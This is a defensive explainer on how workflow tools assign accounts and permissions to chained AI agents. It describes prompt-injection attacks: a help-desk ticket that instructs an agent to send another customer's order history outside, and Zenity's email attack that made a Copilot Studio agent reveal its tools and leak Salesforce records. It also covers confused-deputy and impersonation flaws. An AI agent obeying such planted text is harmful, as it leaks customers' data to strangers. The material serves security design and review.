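# Permissions and identities in workflow tools that chain AI agents

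## How workflow tools connect AI agents, and what identity and permission mean in them

A workflow tool is software that runs a series of steps across several applications. When an invoice arrives by email, for example, the tool might save the attachment to a shared folder, add a row to a spreadsheet and post a message in the finance team's chat. Some tools, such as n8n, Zapier, ServiceNow and Microsoft Copilot Studio, let people assemble the steps on a visual canvas. Others, such as LangGraph, are code frameworks for programmers. The person who sets up a workflow is called its builder, or "maker" in Microsoft's terms. All of these tools now let builders add AI agents to a workflow. An agent is a step in which a language model decides what to do next and which tools to use, and it can also hand work to another agent.

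Every step that touches another application runs under some account and with some set of permissions. In the invoice example, the spreadsheet's history shows which account added the row, and that account does not belong to the supplier who sent the email. This hardly matters for invoices, because the steps never change, but it matters a good deal when a model chooses the steps as it reads text written by strangers.

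### The parts of a workflow

Vendors use different names for mostly the same parts. n8n's *Key concept glossary* defines a workflow as a collection of "nodes", or steps, which fetch, send and process data and can branch, merge and loop. A step called the trigger starts the workflow in response to an event such as a chat message, an incoming email, a scheduled time or a web request. One workflow can also call another, so the event that led to a step may have started a chain several workflows earlier.

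A step that connects to an outside application needs a stored credential, which can be a username and password, an API key (a long secret string that a program uses instead of a password) or a token (described below). The builder enters the credential once, and the step then logs in without asking anyone. According to n8n's *Create and edit credentials*, the tool by default uses the same credential regardless of who runs the workflow. The account that the step uses in the outside application is its run-as identity. This account can belong to the builder, the person who started the workflow or a program, but some tools limit the choice. Microsoft notes that Copilot Studio agents that start from an event use only the builder's credentials.

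A workflow can use a language model without letting the model choose the steps. In n8n, a step called a chain sends text to a model and other components in a fixed order. A chain might summarise each new support ticket and post the summary to a channel. The wording of the summary will vary, but the steps always follow the same order, which a reviewer can see on the workflow canvas. n8n's *What agents do* describes an agent as "a chain that knows how to make decisions". An agent given the same ticket, some instructions and a list of tools decides whether to look up the customer, issue a refund or ask a question. It typically calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next several times in one run. The canvas therefore shows the actions an agent could take, but not which ones it will take or in what order.

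An agent's tools are the functions it can call. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides them into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something, for example by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. Retrieval tools can bring in text that an outsider wrote, so an agent that can only read is still a risk if it can pass what it reads to an agent that can act.

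When a workflow has several tools or agents, a component called the orchestrator picks which one acts next. In Copilot Studio, the orchestrator is a language model that turns a message or an event into a plan, an ordered list of steps that the software then carries out. Microsoft tells builders that the orchestrator picks a tool largely by how well the tool's name and description match the request, so a tool named "TranslateText" will do better than one named "Flow1". The name a builder gives a tool therefore partly determines where company data goes.

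Microsoft recommends combining fixed steps and model-chosen steps in the same workflow. It advises keeping payments, deletions and other irreversible actions in rule-based steps that the model cannot alter, adding a human approval step partway through medium-risk processes, and letting the orchestrator plan freely only for lower-risk requests such as looking up information.

### A help desk with three agents

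A company might run its customer help desk through such a workflow. The trigger is a new ticket, which anyone who knows the support address can create by sending an email. An intake agent reads the ticket, works out what the sender wants and calls two other agents as needed, so it is also the orchestrator. The records agent looks up and changes customer records, using a stored credential for the customer database. The mail agent sends messages from the help desk's address, using a stored credential for that mailbox. For example, when a customer writes that she has moved house, the intake agent passes her new address to the records agent, which saves it, and the mail agent writes back to confirm.

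Someone who has to build this workflow, or to sign it off as safe, needs answers to three questions:

1. Under whose account does each step act?
2. Who can set it off?
3. What can text in a ticket make it do?

The question about accounts is the easiest to answer, because a reviewer can go through the settings of each step. It is harder to work out who can set off the workflow. Nobody gave the public access to the records agent, yet anyone who writes a ticket can trigger it indirectly. A full answer has to include every action that a trigger makes possible through all the agents behind it, which is the trigger's reach. A reviewer can't tell from the settings alone what a ticket can make the workflow do, because that depends partly on how a model responds to text that nobody has written yet. A builder can limit what a ticket can do, mostly through identities and permissions.

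### Identity, permission and OAuth

Authentication establishes who is acting, and authorization determines what that party may do. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that when an agent acts for a person, the system has to authenticate both the agent's software and the person, and capture the person's intention to delegate. South observes that logs frequently record an agent's action on a user's behalf in the same way as the user's own action, so an investigator cannot tell afterwards which of them acted.

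*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes permissions, grants and approvals. A permission is one specific operation that a policy allows. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation or of an extension to the grant. Zhou and Zhang also warn against inferring permission from availability. If the mail tool is on the intake agent's list, the agent can call it, but the list doesn't show what the agent is allowed to send or to whom.

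Workflow tools commonly connect to applications through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use part of someone's account without having the password. Before OAuth, people simply gave the program their password. That gave it the run of the whole account, and the only way to cut it off was to change the password, which cut off every other program as well. The current text is a draft by Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, which merges the 2012 standard with later amendments and drops features that proved insecure. For the help desk's mail agent it works roughly like this:

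1. The builder consents. When she adds the mail step, the workflow tool sends her browser to the mail provider's own login page. She logs in there, sees what the tool wants to do and agrees. The workflow tool never handles her password.
2. The provider issues an access token. This is a string of characters that the workflow tool presents with each request, as proof of what she agreed to.
3. The token has a scope, a list of the actions that it allows. A read-only scope, for instance, lets a program read messages and refuses it everything else. OAuth itself defines no scopes; each provider writes its own, so a builder can cut permissions only as finely as the provider has chosen to.
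4. The token expires. Access tokens are short-lived, to limit the damage if one leaks. The provider may also issue a refresh token, which the workflow tool can exchange for new access tokens without going back to the builder. That is how a workflow can still be running months after she clicked "agree". Hardt and colleagues mention one arrangement in which a refresh token stays alive as long as the program uses it every seven days, and a workflow on a daily schedule would meet that condition indefinitely.
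5. The builder or the provider can revoke access before the token expires. After that the workflow tool has to ask for consent again.

Scope and revocation both limit an agent a little less than they appear to. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one approved summary to one named recipient. If the system turns this permission into a token whose scope is "send mail", the mail service will correctly accept the token as valid and let the agent write to anyone. Either the mail service has to check the user's limits itself, or something else has to enforce them before the request reaches it.

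Revoking access does not always take effect immediately. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires providers to be able to revoke refresh tokens but only recommends that they be able to revoke access tokens. Some access tokens contain all the details the receiving application needs to check them without contacting the issuer. Such a token keeps working until it expires unless the provider has built an extra channel to announce the revocation. Revocation also does not undo earlier actions. As Zhou and Zhang note, it does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and it cannot recall a message from the recipient's inbox.

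Hardt and colleagues state explicitly that OAuth is a protocol for authorization, not authentication. In the help desk, the mail agent's token is evidence that the builder once agreed to a set of actions. It contains no information about who wrote today's ticket or whether that person should benefit from what the builder agreed to.

A builder can avoid lending out her own account by using a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. OAuth also supports this by letting the program obtain a token with its own credentials, under a prior arrangement, without a user clicking "agree". OpenFn, another workflow tool, accepts personal logins but recommends a dedicated service account or "integration user" with access only through the application's programming interface. The builder can then limit the account's rights to what the job needs, the logs show a program's name, and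 the workflow does not stop when she leaves the company. But one service account usually serves everyone who can set off the workflow, so its rights have to cover the most that any of them might need, which will be more than most of them have themselves.

Another common standard in this field is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The AI application acts as a client, and an MCP server offers it tools and data. The first design had no authentication, as South recounts, but its developers have since adopted OAuth 2.1. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a fifth release that further strengthens authorization.

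### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but obeys as an instruction. It is possible because a language model receives its orders and its material in the same stream of words, with no dependable mark to separate them. Kim and colleagues distinguish a direct form, in which the attacker controls part of what the user types to the agent, from an indirect form, in which the attacker plants the text in a web page or document and waits for an agent to retrieve it. (A support ticket falls somewhere between the two, since its author is at once the user and a stranger.)

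Suppose a customer submits a ticket about a late parcel. Below the signature, the customer has added an instruction that support must, before replying, look up another customer and send that person's full order history to an outside address for verification. A human clerk would ignore this or ask a colleague. The intake agent may treat it as part of its task, request the history from the records agent and pass the result to the mail agent. The person who wrote the ticket can trigger this without a login to any of the company's systems.

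A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* describes how MCP servers can become confused deputies. The protocol does not inherently pass along the user's identity with a request, so a server with high privileges may carry out an action without identifying the user it is acting for.

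The help desk can produce a confused deputy even without hidden instructions. Someone writes an ordinary ticket asking the help desk to change the contact email on someone else's account. The records agent has permission to edit every customer record because its job requires it. The database checks the agent's credential, finds it valid and saves the change. The impostor can now request a password reset and receive the link. Each check worked as designed, but none compared the sender of the ticket with the owner of the account.

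The two problems often occur together, but they need different fixes. Prompt injection is a way for an attacker to steer a program, while the confused deputy problem concerns whose authority the program uses. A filter for malicious instructions would not stop the polite ticket, which contains none. If the sender's identity were verified and the records agent could open only the record of the customer whose ticket it was handling, both the change of email and the theft of the order history would fail, even if the intake agent treated the attacker's request as legitimate.

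### Why checking the user's rights is not enough

Conventional business software checks whether a user has the right to make a request and, if so, carries it out. This works because the request is close to what the user wants. A click on a button is, as South puts it, a clear and auditable grant of intent, and a programmer decided in advance what the button would do. With an agent, the user states a goal and the model picks the actions. Zhou and Zhang point out that different routes to one goal can involve different data and services, and that permission for one route need not cover another; the model may also change its route because of something it reads on the way. An action can therefore be within the user's rights even though the user never asked for it. Suppose a support manager who is entitled to export the whole customer database asks an agent to summarise the day's tickets, and a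 line planted in one of them leads the agent to run the export. The permission check passes because the manager has the right to export the data. When a stranger's email triggers the workflow, the sender has no account in the company's systems, so the only rights left to check are those of the run-as identity.

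## Who starts a workflow, and whose identity each step uses

A step can act as a particular person only if that person has logged in and the workflow tool can connect the login to the current run. Some triggers rule this out, so the choice of trigger often determines whose account later steps use.

An employee who opens an agent in Microsoft Teams has already logged in through her company's directory, so the workflow tool can identify her and prompt her to log in to any other application that a step needs. It cannot identify a visitor who follows an anonymous link. An incoming email includes the sender's address, but this does not log the sender in, and the tool cannot turn it into a token for the customer database. A scheduled run has no sender. For a web request, the calling program often presents a shared key, which identifies the program but not a person. According to n8n's *End-user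 credentials*, a builder can instead require the caller to log in as an n8n user, which links the run to a person.

The platforms handle a missing user differently. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, Copilot Studio agents that start from an email, a new file or a schedule need the builder's credentials for every action that requires a login, because otherwise they would stop and wait for someone to sign in. Workato, a workflow tool whose agents are called "genies", has no such workaround for steps that use the user's own login. Its *Verified user access* warns that these steps fail when a workflow gives the genie a task with no user in the conversation. They also fail when another program calls the genie over MCP, because the login at that level only determines who may call the genie. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* says that automatically triggered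 agents run in a "system session" that belongs to no individual. In Workday, a personnel and finance system, agents that start from a trigger or a schedule are called "ambient" and act as themselves, according to its *Agent Interaction Policy*.

Microsoft has been planning for some time to let event triggers use the credentials of people other than the builder. A notice on cloudscout.one (2025) gave 2 June 2025 as the release date, and Kiser's *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1* lists the same feature among the updates for 2026. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* still lists the builder's account as the only choice, so builders should plan on that.

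### Agents that anyone with the link can use

An agent that people can use without signing in can be harmless, such as one that greets visitors to a bank's website and answers questions about opening hours. The danger comes from the stored credentials the agent uses.

In a February 2026 post on ten common mistakes in setting up agents, Microsoft describes a help desk agent that someone on a support team connects to an internal database through an MCP tool. The builder requires no login because the agent is "only" for colleagues, so anyone with the link can query the database. Microsoft finds more than half of the ten mistakes in this agent and says such agents are common in real companies, but gives no figures.

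Copilot Studio requires a Microsoft login by default. Builders who switch it off see a warning before they publish, and administrators can forbid switching it off. *The Admin Control That Closes the Door Before "Hello"*, a June 2026 Microsoft post, describes a policy, then in preview, with four levels. The loosest allows anonymous agents, and the strictest allows only the built-in Microsoft login. When a builder configures the login by hand, visitors can open a conversation and read the builder's greeting, which might mention something internal, before they sign in. The strictest level also prevents this. Existing agents that do not comply with the policy stop responding until their builders fix them, so Microsoft advises administrators to count the affected agents before turning it on.

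An agent can require every user to sign in to the chat window and still run all its tools under its builder's account, because the chat login does not determine which account the tools use.

### What the platforms offer

A step can run under the builder's account, the account of the person who started the workflow, a service account, or the agent's own identity. No platform in the table presents the choice in exactly these terms. For example, n8n's "fixed" credential may be the builder's login or a service account, depending on what the builder entered.

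| Platform | Choices | When no user is present | Limits on acting as the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | End-user credentials (default for connectors and flows) or builder credentials | Builder credentials only | The user must be there to sign in |
| n8n | Fixed credential (default) or end-user credential | Fixed credential | Enterprise plan only; in preview, and n8n advises against production use; OAuth only; manual, chat, form, web request and MCP triggers only, some of them with n8n's own login switched on |
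| Workato | The end user's connection or the workflow's own connection, chosen for each action | The workflow's own connection; steps on the user's connection fail | OAuth with the user's consent only; the user needs an account in the target application |
| Workday | Delegate mode (the user's permissions) or ambient mode (the agent's own) | Ambient mode | The user must be in a group allowed to use that skill of the agent |
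| ServiceNow | "Dynamic user" (default), with the privileges of whoever began the interaction, or "AI user", a dedicated account | A system session, or the AI user | An approved list can narrow the user's roles |

### The builder's account

Every run uses the token that the builder obtained when she added the tool, so the target application records each action as hers, even those she doesn't know about.

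Builders choose to run an agent with their own access because this works with every trigger and the people who use the agent need no account in the target application. In a support thread from January 2026, Duffy describes an agent that answers colleagues' questions with data from ServiceNow. Duffy had read-only access, considered that enough, and wanted the agent to use it for everyone. This does little harm if all the colleagues are allowed to see everything Duffy can see.

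An agent that runs on its builder's account usually has access to far more than it needs. Microsoft warns in its February 2026 post that every user of such an agent inherits the builder's permissions. If a payroll manager builds an agent to answer questions about holiday allowances, and her account can also read salaries, a colleague may be able to get salaries from the agent. The arrangement can also bypass rules that require two people for one transaction. If the person who approves purchases builds the purchasing agent, an employee who is only allowed to request purchases may be able to get the agent to approve them.

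If the company closes the builder's account when she leaves, the token stops working and the workflow breaks, possibly with nobody left who knows how it was built. If the connection survives, the agent keeps access that nobody reviews. Microsoft includes these "orphaned agents" in its list of ten mistakes.

### Which credentials Copilot Studio uses by default

Microsoft's February 2026 post contradicts itself on whose credentials tools use by default. It says builders sometimes leave their own credentials in place because these are the default for "certain tools", which it does not name. A few lines later it says tools use end-user credentials by default. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, says in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that Copilot Studio defaults to the creator's credentials for a tool's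 connection, and that the agent typically acts with the creator's access.

For connectors and flows, which make up most of an agent's tools, the default appears to be end-user credentials. Microsoft says so in its documentation of the security scan that runs before publishing, and the scan warns builders who change the setting. A November 2025 post on the blog It Ain't Boring is consistent with this. It describes an MCP tool that was set to end-user credentials and kept prompting its builder to connect, even though the connection was working. The builder had to find the setting and manually select "maker-provided credentials".

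Event triggers are the documented exception, since they can use only the builder's account. They may be what Microsoft meant by "certain tools". The administrators' page on credential options is a second likely source of confusion. Microsoft notes there that both kinds are enabled by default, which means that a builder may choose either one, not that a new tool starts out with the builder's login.

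Maxwell-Stewart cites no settings or measurements that contradict the documentation, so he is probably wrong about the default for ordinary tools. He could still be right about how most agents run. Both builders above used their own credentials because that was the setting that worked, and others have presumably done the same. Neither Microsoft nor BeyondTrust says how many agents run this way. A reviewer should open each tool and read the "credentials to use" setting.

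### The administrator's block on builder credentials

An administrator can allow only end-user credentials across an environment (a separate workspace with its own data and policies) or a group of environments. The setting is in the Power Platform admin center, the console companies use to manage Copilot Studio.

Microsoft has postponed the general release of this control more than once. Its notices to administrators, which several sites republish, gave the date as 19 September 2025 in Handsontek's copy, *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication*, then 30 October 2025 in a copy at itelio, and 25 August 2026 in a later itelio copy. Microsoft's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026), a roadmap entry from July 2026, helps reconcile these dates by listing the preview for September 2025 and general availability for August 2026. Administrators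 can most likely use the setting now, because the August 2026 date has passed and Microsoft's documentation gives full instructions for it with no preview label. But the notices also say that it is off by default, so builder credentials are blocked only in companies where someone has turned it on.

Turning on the block immediately switches every tool of every agent in the environment to end-user credentials, and people who start a new conversation have to sign in to each connected service. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail because nobody is there to sign in. Microsoft says the control blocks stored credentials of any type, including API keys, which suggests that a service account would not get around it. A company that wants the block but also wants an agent to read its support inbox will have to run that agent in a separate environment without the block.

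Microsoft is also developing a narrower control, which stops a builder from sharing an agent that relies on her credentials but still lets her use it herself (*Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing*, 2026). Public preview was due on 24 July 2026 and general availability in September, according to itelio.

### Zenity's test of an email-triggered agent

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio to pass customer requests to the right consultant. Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, built a simplified copy and attacked it. *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes the set-up. Any email to the customer service address triggered the agent. It had a file that matched customers with their representatives, a tool that fetched records from Salesforce (a widely used customer database)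 and a tool that sent email. No person took part once the agent was running.

The researchers emailed the address as outsiders. Their early emails contained text that the agent wrongly treated as a change to its instructions, and it replied with the names of its files and tools. They then used those names to request the contents. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the agent sent the entire file, about ten rows in this small copy, and then dozens of complete Salesforce records, as many as fit in one message.

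The outsiders had no account in any of these systems, but they didn't need one because Microsoft's rules for event triggers require an agent like this to reach Salesforce with its builder's credentials. Salesforce would therefore have treated the request as coming from the person who set up the connection, who was allowed to read the records. End-user credentials would have prevented the leak only by preventing the agent from running.

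Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March, released a fix on 24 April, rated the problem critical and paid a bounty of $8,000. After the fix, Zenity's emails no longer triggered the problem. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but the researchers concluded from their own tests that it was mainly a filter that recognises injected instructions. They expect differently worded instructions to get past it. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, an article from Office 365 for IT Pros, expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports but takes this one seriously because Microsoft did. It also agrees about the filter's limits.

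The test shows that an agent of this design could leak its data in early 2025, but not that McKinsey's own agent ever did. The fix did not change whose account such an agent uses. Zenity advises builders to list the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. This is sound advice for an internal mailbox, but it does little for a customer service desk, which has to accept email from strangers.

### The account of the person who set the workflow off

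If a step acts as the person who started the run, the target application can apply the limits it already has for that person. In n8n, a project administrator enters the details that identify n8n to an application such as Gmail in a template. Each user then consents once through OAuth, and n8n stores a separate connection for each of them, so the workflow reads the inbox of whoever runs it. Workato uses the same arrangement and asks for consent in the chat the first time a step needs it.

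When a step uses the user's identity, the target application's log shows the user's name. Microsoft says that with most Copilot Studio connectors the log also shows that an agent was involved, which partly addresses South's complaint that logs do not distinguish users' actions from agents'. Workato recommends using the user's identity when who created a record matters for an audit, or when people should see through the agent only what they could see without it. For example, someone with limited rights in Salesforce has the same limits when working through a Workato genie.

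Workday checks whether the user belongs to a group that may use the agent's skill before it makes the usual check of whether she has the right to the data or the action. An employee who is allowed to create job requisitions herself still cannot have the recruiting agent create one unless she is in the recruiters' group. A company can use the group check to stop people who have broad rights from using an agent they should not use.

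As the table shows, a step can act as the user only if she is present and has her own account in the target application, and if the application supports OAuth. Even then, the support manager's ticket-summarising agent could export the customer database, because the manager has the right to do so. ServiceNow addresses this problem with role masking. Its *Role masking for AI agents* explains that the agent gets only the roles that the user holds and that also appear on an approved list. If the summarising agent's list contains only the role for reading tickets, the agent doesn't get the manager's export right.

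n8n's version has a consequence for whoever has to investigate an incident. When a step uses an end-user credential, only the person who triggered the run can see the data that went in and came out. Everyone else with access to the workflow, including the administrators of the whole installation, sees when it ran, whether it succeeded and that it used such a credential, with the data itself blacked out. This is what most people would want for their own inbox. It also means that if a planted email makes an agent search someone's mailbox, the security team cannot find out from n8n's records what it found there without that person's help. And the privacy extends only as far as the step. n8n lets a builder combine both kinds of credential in one workflow, and its own example reads each user's private calendar and posts the result through a shared Slack account.

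No step logs in as the builder, so little changes when she leaves. The template is the only thing everyone depends on. Deleting it also deletes every user's connection, and n8n warns about this beforehand.

### When the platform gets the user wrong

Acting as the user is safe only if the platform correctly identifies that user. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that sells security for business software, found that an outsider could impersonate any user on ServiceNow (CVE-2025-12420).

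Costello attributes the flaw to two causes. ServiceNow had added channels that let outside programs talk to its AI agents, and it protected them with a secret that was the same for every customer. Once a caller presented that secret and an email address, the system linked the caller to the account with that address, without asking for a password or a second factor. Someone who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could therefore give orders as that administrator.

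Impersonation alone achieved little, because replies went to an address the attacker did not control. It became serious because ServiceNow shipped a sample agent that could create records in any table. Costello used that agent to create a new account, give it administrator rights and log in. The agent acted as designed for the person the platform had identified, but the platform had identified the wrong person.

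ServiceNow itself states that an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. Its statement appears in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, which rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. The details of the shared secret and the email check come from AppOmni. AppOmni also called this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found up to then, but it sells protection against such flaws and so has an interest in making that claim. ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October 2025, a week after the report, and later removed the sample agent. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded none in its January 2026 assessment.

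### A service account

The workflow tool logs in to a service account with the account's own key or secret, so a service account suits workflows where nobody can be asked to log in, such as those triggered by customers' emails, nightly schedules, or requests from other programs. For applications that don't support OAuth, Workato describes a shared service account as the only alternative to storing someone's personal login.

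The target application's log does not show who requested the action. Workato suggests a partial remedy for applications such as Jira, a task tracker. The service account creates the ticket and enters the employee's name in the "reporter" field, so whoever handles the ticket can see who asked for it. Jira still checks the service account's permissions rather than the employee's, and the reliability of the name depends on the step that fills it in.

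ServiceNow's "AI user" is a service account made for agents, with roles that stay the same whoever calls the agent. ServiceNow recommends it only where the agent needs rights that its callers lack, so its purpose is to let people get results they could not get themselves. An agent's access list controls who may call it but not what it can do afterwards, and role masking does not apply to AI users. The account's roles are therefore the main limit on the agent, and they have to be narrow from the start. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, notes that builders must now go through the access settings before they can save an agent.

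ServiceNow checks each agent in a chain against the run-as identity of the agent immediately before it. If the help desk's intake agent ran as an AI user, ServiceNow would check the records agent against the AI user's roles, not the rights of the employee who asked the question.

When the builder leaves, the workflow keeps running, but the company has to make someone else responsible for the account. It also has to change the key if she could have copied it.

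### An identity issued to the agent

Several workflows often share one service account. Microsoft now gives each agent its own identity in Entra, the directory where its business customers keep their accounts. Microsoft says the product, Entra Agent ID, is generally available. Copilot Studio has automatically issued these identities to new agents since 18 March 2026. Customers have been able to opt out, but Microsoft describes that option as temporary. Microsoft also publishes instructions for agents built with other tools, including n8n.

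When each agent has its own identity, an administrator can see it in the same console as the company's employees, follow its logins separately and cut it off without affecting the others. Leaked keys are also less of a worry. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* explains that Microsoft controls the mechanism that issues the tokens, and that nobody at the customer, including administrators, can generate one.

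A Copilot Studio agent that has its own identity uses it to authenticate to channels such as Teams, but its tools usually reach other applications through connections that belong to the user or the builder. When the builder publishes the agent, Copilot Studio attaches a list of permissions to the identity, one for each connector. Each permission covers everything the connector can do, or only certain actions if the builder picked them individually. Administrators can read the list for any agent, but Microsoft enforces it at run time only when the agent runs in Teams. The list omits custom connectors, MCP servers and tools that call a web interface directly.

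In Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, an agent can act under its own identity. Microsoft (2026) announced a feature, which entered public preview in May 2026, that lets administrators create a Dataverse user for the agent, assign it security roles and follow its actions in the audit log. Workday's ambient agents also act under their own identities. Giving an agent its own identity provides a clear record of which agent did what and lets the company grant it only the permissions its job requires. However, neither this approach nor a service account solves the confused deputy problem.

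Microsoft also offers no way to convert an existing Copilot Studio agent into one with its own identity, so a company has to build a new agent, reconnect everything and retire the original. Microsoft advises against doing this for agents in heavy daily use until it provides an automatic route. The agents that a company relies on most may therefore be the last to get their own identities. Some controls, such as blocking an agent's access under risky conditions, also require additional paid licences.

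Microsoft has planned most carefully for the builder's departure. Each agent identity has a sponsor, a person responsible for the agent, who is initially its owner. When the sponsor changes jobs or leaves, Entra can notify her manager and transfer the sponsorship automatically. But the transfer does not change the credentials the agent's tools use. If they still log in to Salesforce as the builder who left, someone has to replace those connections by hand.

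## Sharing workflows and stored credentials among colleagues

Colleagues often run, improve or take over a workflow that one of them built. When the builder shares the workflow, they gain some access to the accounts its steps log in to, and the tool's sharing rules determine how much.

### Seeing a secret and using it

Most of these rules depend on the difference between seeing a secret and using it. Someone who can see the password or API key in a stored credential can copy it, use it from any computer and keep it after leaving the company. The only remedy is to change the password or key in the application. Someone who can only use the credential must go through the workflow tool, which logs in for her without showing the secret, and a colleague can withdraw her access in the tool's settings.

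n8n calls the lesser right "Can use". According to n8n's *Share credentials securely*, it lets a person run and publish workflows with a credential but not see or edit its details. Zapier has a similar arrangement for its stored credentials, which it calls app connections. Colleagues can build workflows on a shared connection without knowing the login details.

Hiding a credential's secret from colleagues does little to limit what they can do with the account. Zapier points out that people who share a connection to an email account can read the emails that trigger or test their workflows and can send messages from that address. It suggests sharing a separate mailbox created for this purpose.

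A stored key is safe only if the workflow tool controls where it is sent. The tool has to send the key to an application to log in, so anyone who can choose the destination can receive the key. For many credentials, n8n lets the builder list the web domains to which its general-purpose HTTP Request step may send them. If the setting is "All", the step may send the credential to any address, and a colleague who has permission only to use the credential can probably obtain the key. Builders should fill in the list before they share anything.

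GitLab's database of software flaws describes one in which several of n8n's AI steps ignored the list when a user supplied her own address for the model service. Until n8n fixed this, a colleague with use-only access could obtain the secret itself.

### Projects and roles in n8n

n8n groups workflows and credentials into projects. Every user has a personal project, and paid plans add team projects that several people can work in, according to n8n's *Organize work in projects*. Members of a team project can have one of three standard roles, which n8n's *See available roles* sets out. Admins and editors can run, change and delete the workflows and credentials that the project owns, but only admins can add or remove members. Viewers can look at everything in the project, including past runs, but cannot start a workflow by hand.

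The rules for one person's credential depend on where the workflow is. A user can share a single workflow from her personal project with a colleague, who becomes an "editor" of it. The editor can run, change and export the workflow and view its past runs, but cannot delete it or share it further. n8n's *Share with others* adds that editors can use all the credentials in the workflow, including those not shared with them. They cannot edit the steps that use unshared credentials, which is why n8n calls the arrangement "least privilege".

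Team projects have a stricter rule. A member can put her personal credential into a team workflow without sharing it, but then only she and the people she has shared it with directly can run or publish the workflow. The other members can see which credential the workflow uses but cannot use it. n8n applies the same rule to the owners and administrators of the whole installation. However, it also lets them share any credential there, so an administrator can presumably share a colleague's credential with herself and then run the workflow. The credential's sharing tab would then list her.

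n8n has not always been this strict with administrators. In a forum thread, konradsl, in *Security risk using credentials from other users in the same n8n instance?*, reported being able to select colleagues' private Outlook credentials when adding a step. It had already happened once by accident, because n8n had preselected a credential with a generic name that did not identify its owner. Another forum member replied that this was by design. The current rule for team projects should prevent it there, but it is still worth putting the owner's name in the name of a credential.

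### Two colleagues and one mailbox

Suppose Dana has connected her work mailbox to n8n. Her workflow fetches recent messages from customers, has a model summarise them and posts the summary in a team channel. She wants Joel to look after the workflow while she is on leave. What Joel can do depends on how she shares it. The last three rows assume that he is an editor in the team project.

| What Dana does | Can Joel run her workflow? | Can he use the mailbox in other workflows? | Can he change or delete the credential? |
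|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the workflow from her personal project, but not the credential | Yes | No | No |
| Shares both the workflow and the credential | Yes | Yes | No |
| Puts the workflow in a team project and keeps her credential unshared | No | No | No |
| Puts the workflow in a team project and shares her credential with the project | Yes | Yes, in that project | No |
| Creates the credential in the team project itself | Yes | Yes, in that project | Yes |

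The first row gives Joel more access than Dana may expect, though it looks like the most cautious option that lets him do the job. He cannot open the mailbox step to change which folder it reads, but he can change the steps around it, for example so that the workflow posts the full messages instead of a summary, or posts them somewhere else. He can also open the records of past runs and read the messages the workflow has already fetched.

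The restriction is weaker still if an agent decides what to look for. n8n locks the settings of the mailbox step, but this does not protect the mailbox when the step takes its search terms from an earlier step or from a model. Joel can then edit that earlier step, or the agent's instructions, to determine which of Dana's messages the mailbox step retrieves.

None of the five arrangements is a good way to share a personal mailbox. Dana would do better to set up a separate support mailbox for customers to write to, then create a credential for it in the team project. Joel could then do everything the job requires without having access to Dana's own correspondence.

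### What an n8n project does not separate

n8n states plainly that projects do not isolate infrastructure. All the projects on an installation run on the same copy of the software and the same database. The only thing that keeps one department's credentials from another is a set of checks in n8n's own code.

Some of these checks are strict. For example, a step that reads n8n's data tables can open only those in the workflow's own project, even if the person running the workflow is allowed to see others. n8n deliberately allows some other access across projects. Every workflow can read the installation's global variables, so a builder should never store a key in one. A workflow can also call a workflow in another project and get the result back, if the called workflow's settings allow it. Administrators of the installation can read the saved runs of every project.

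Since July 2026, companies on n8n's Enterprise plan have been able to grant parts of the administrator's power separately. n8n's *Create custom instance roles* warns that some of these permissions let people promote themselves. For instance, someone who can manage members can invite an account they control and make it an administrator. A reviewer checking who has full control of an installation should also count anyone with such a permission.

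### Connections and agents in Zapier

In Zapier, which calls a workflow a "Zap", app connections are private by default. Colleagues who open a shared Zap cannot edit the steps that use someone else's private connection, but they can still read the information that passed through those steps in the Zap's history. If Dana had built her workflow in Zapier and shared it without sharing her connection, Joel could have read the messages it fetched there as well.

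If Dana shares the connection, Joel can edit those steps and also use her mailbox in his own Zaps, including private ones. If she later stops sharing it, he loses the connection in both his own Zaps and the team's. According to Zapier, an owner who wants to remove access completely has to replace the connection in every Zap that uses it. Dana can also make Joel the owner of the connection, but the Zaps would still log in to her mailbox because the account behind the connection does not change.

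A person can be an owner, editor or viewer of a Zapier agent. An owner or editor can rewrite the agent's instructions, add and remove tools, and change its connections, but only the owner can delete it. A viewer can read the instructions, see how everyone has used the agent, and run it or chat with it. In n8n, by contrast, a project viewer cannot start anything manually. A builder who moves from n8n to Zapier and makes everyone in the company a viewer of an agent therefore lets them all run it with whatever connections it has.

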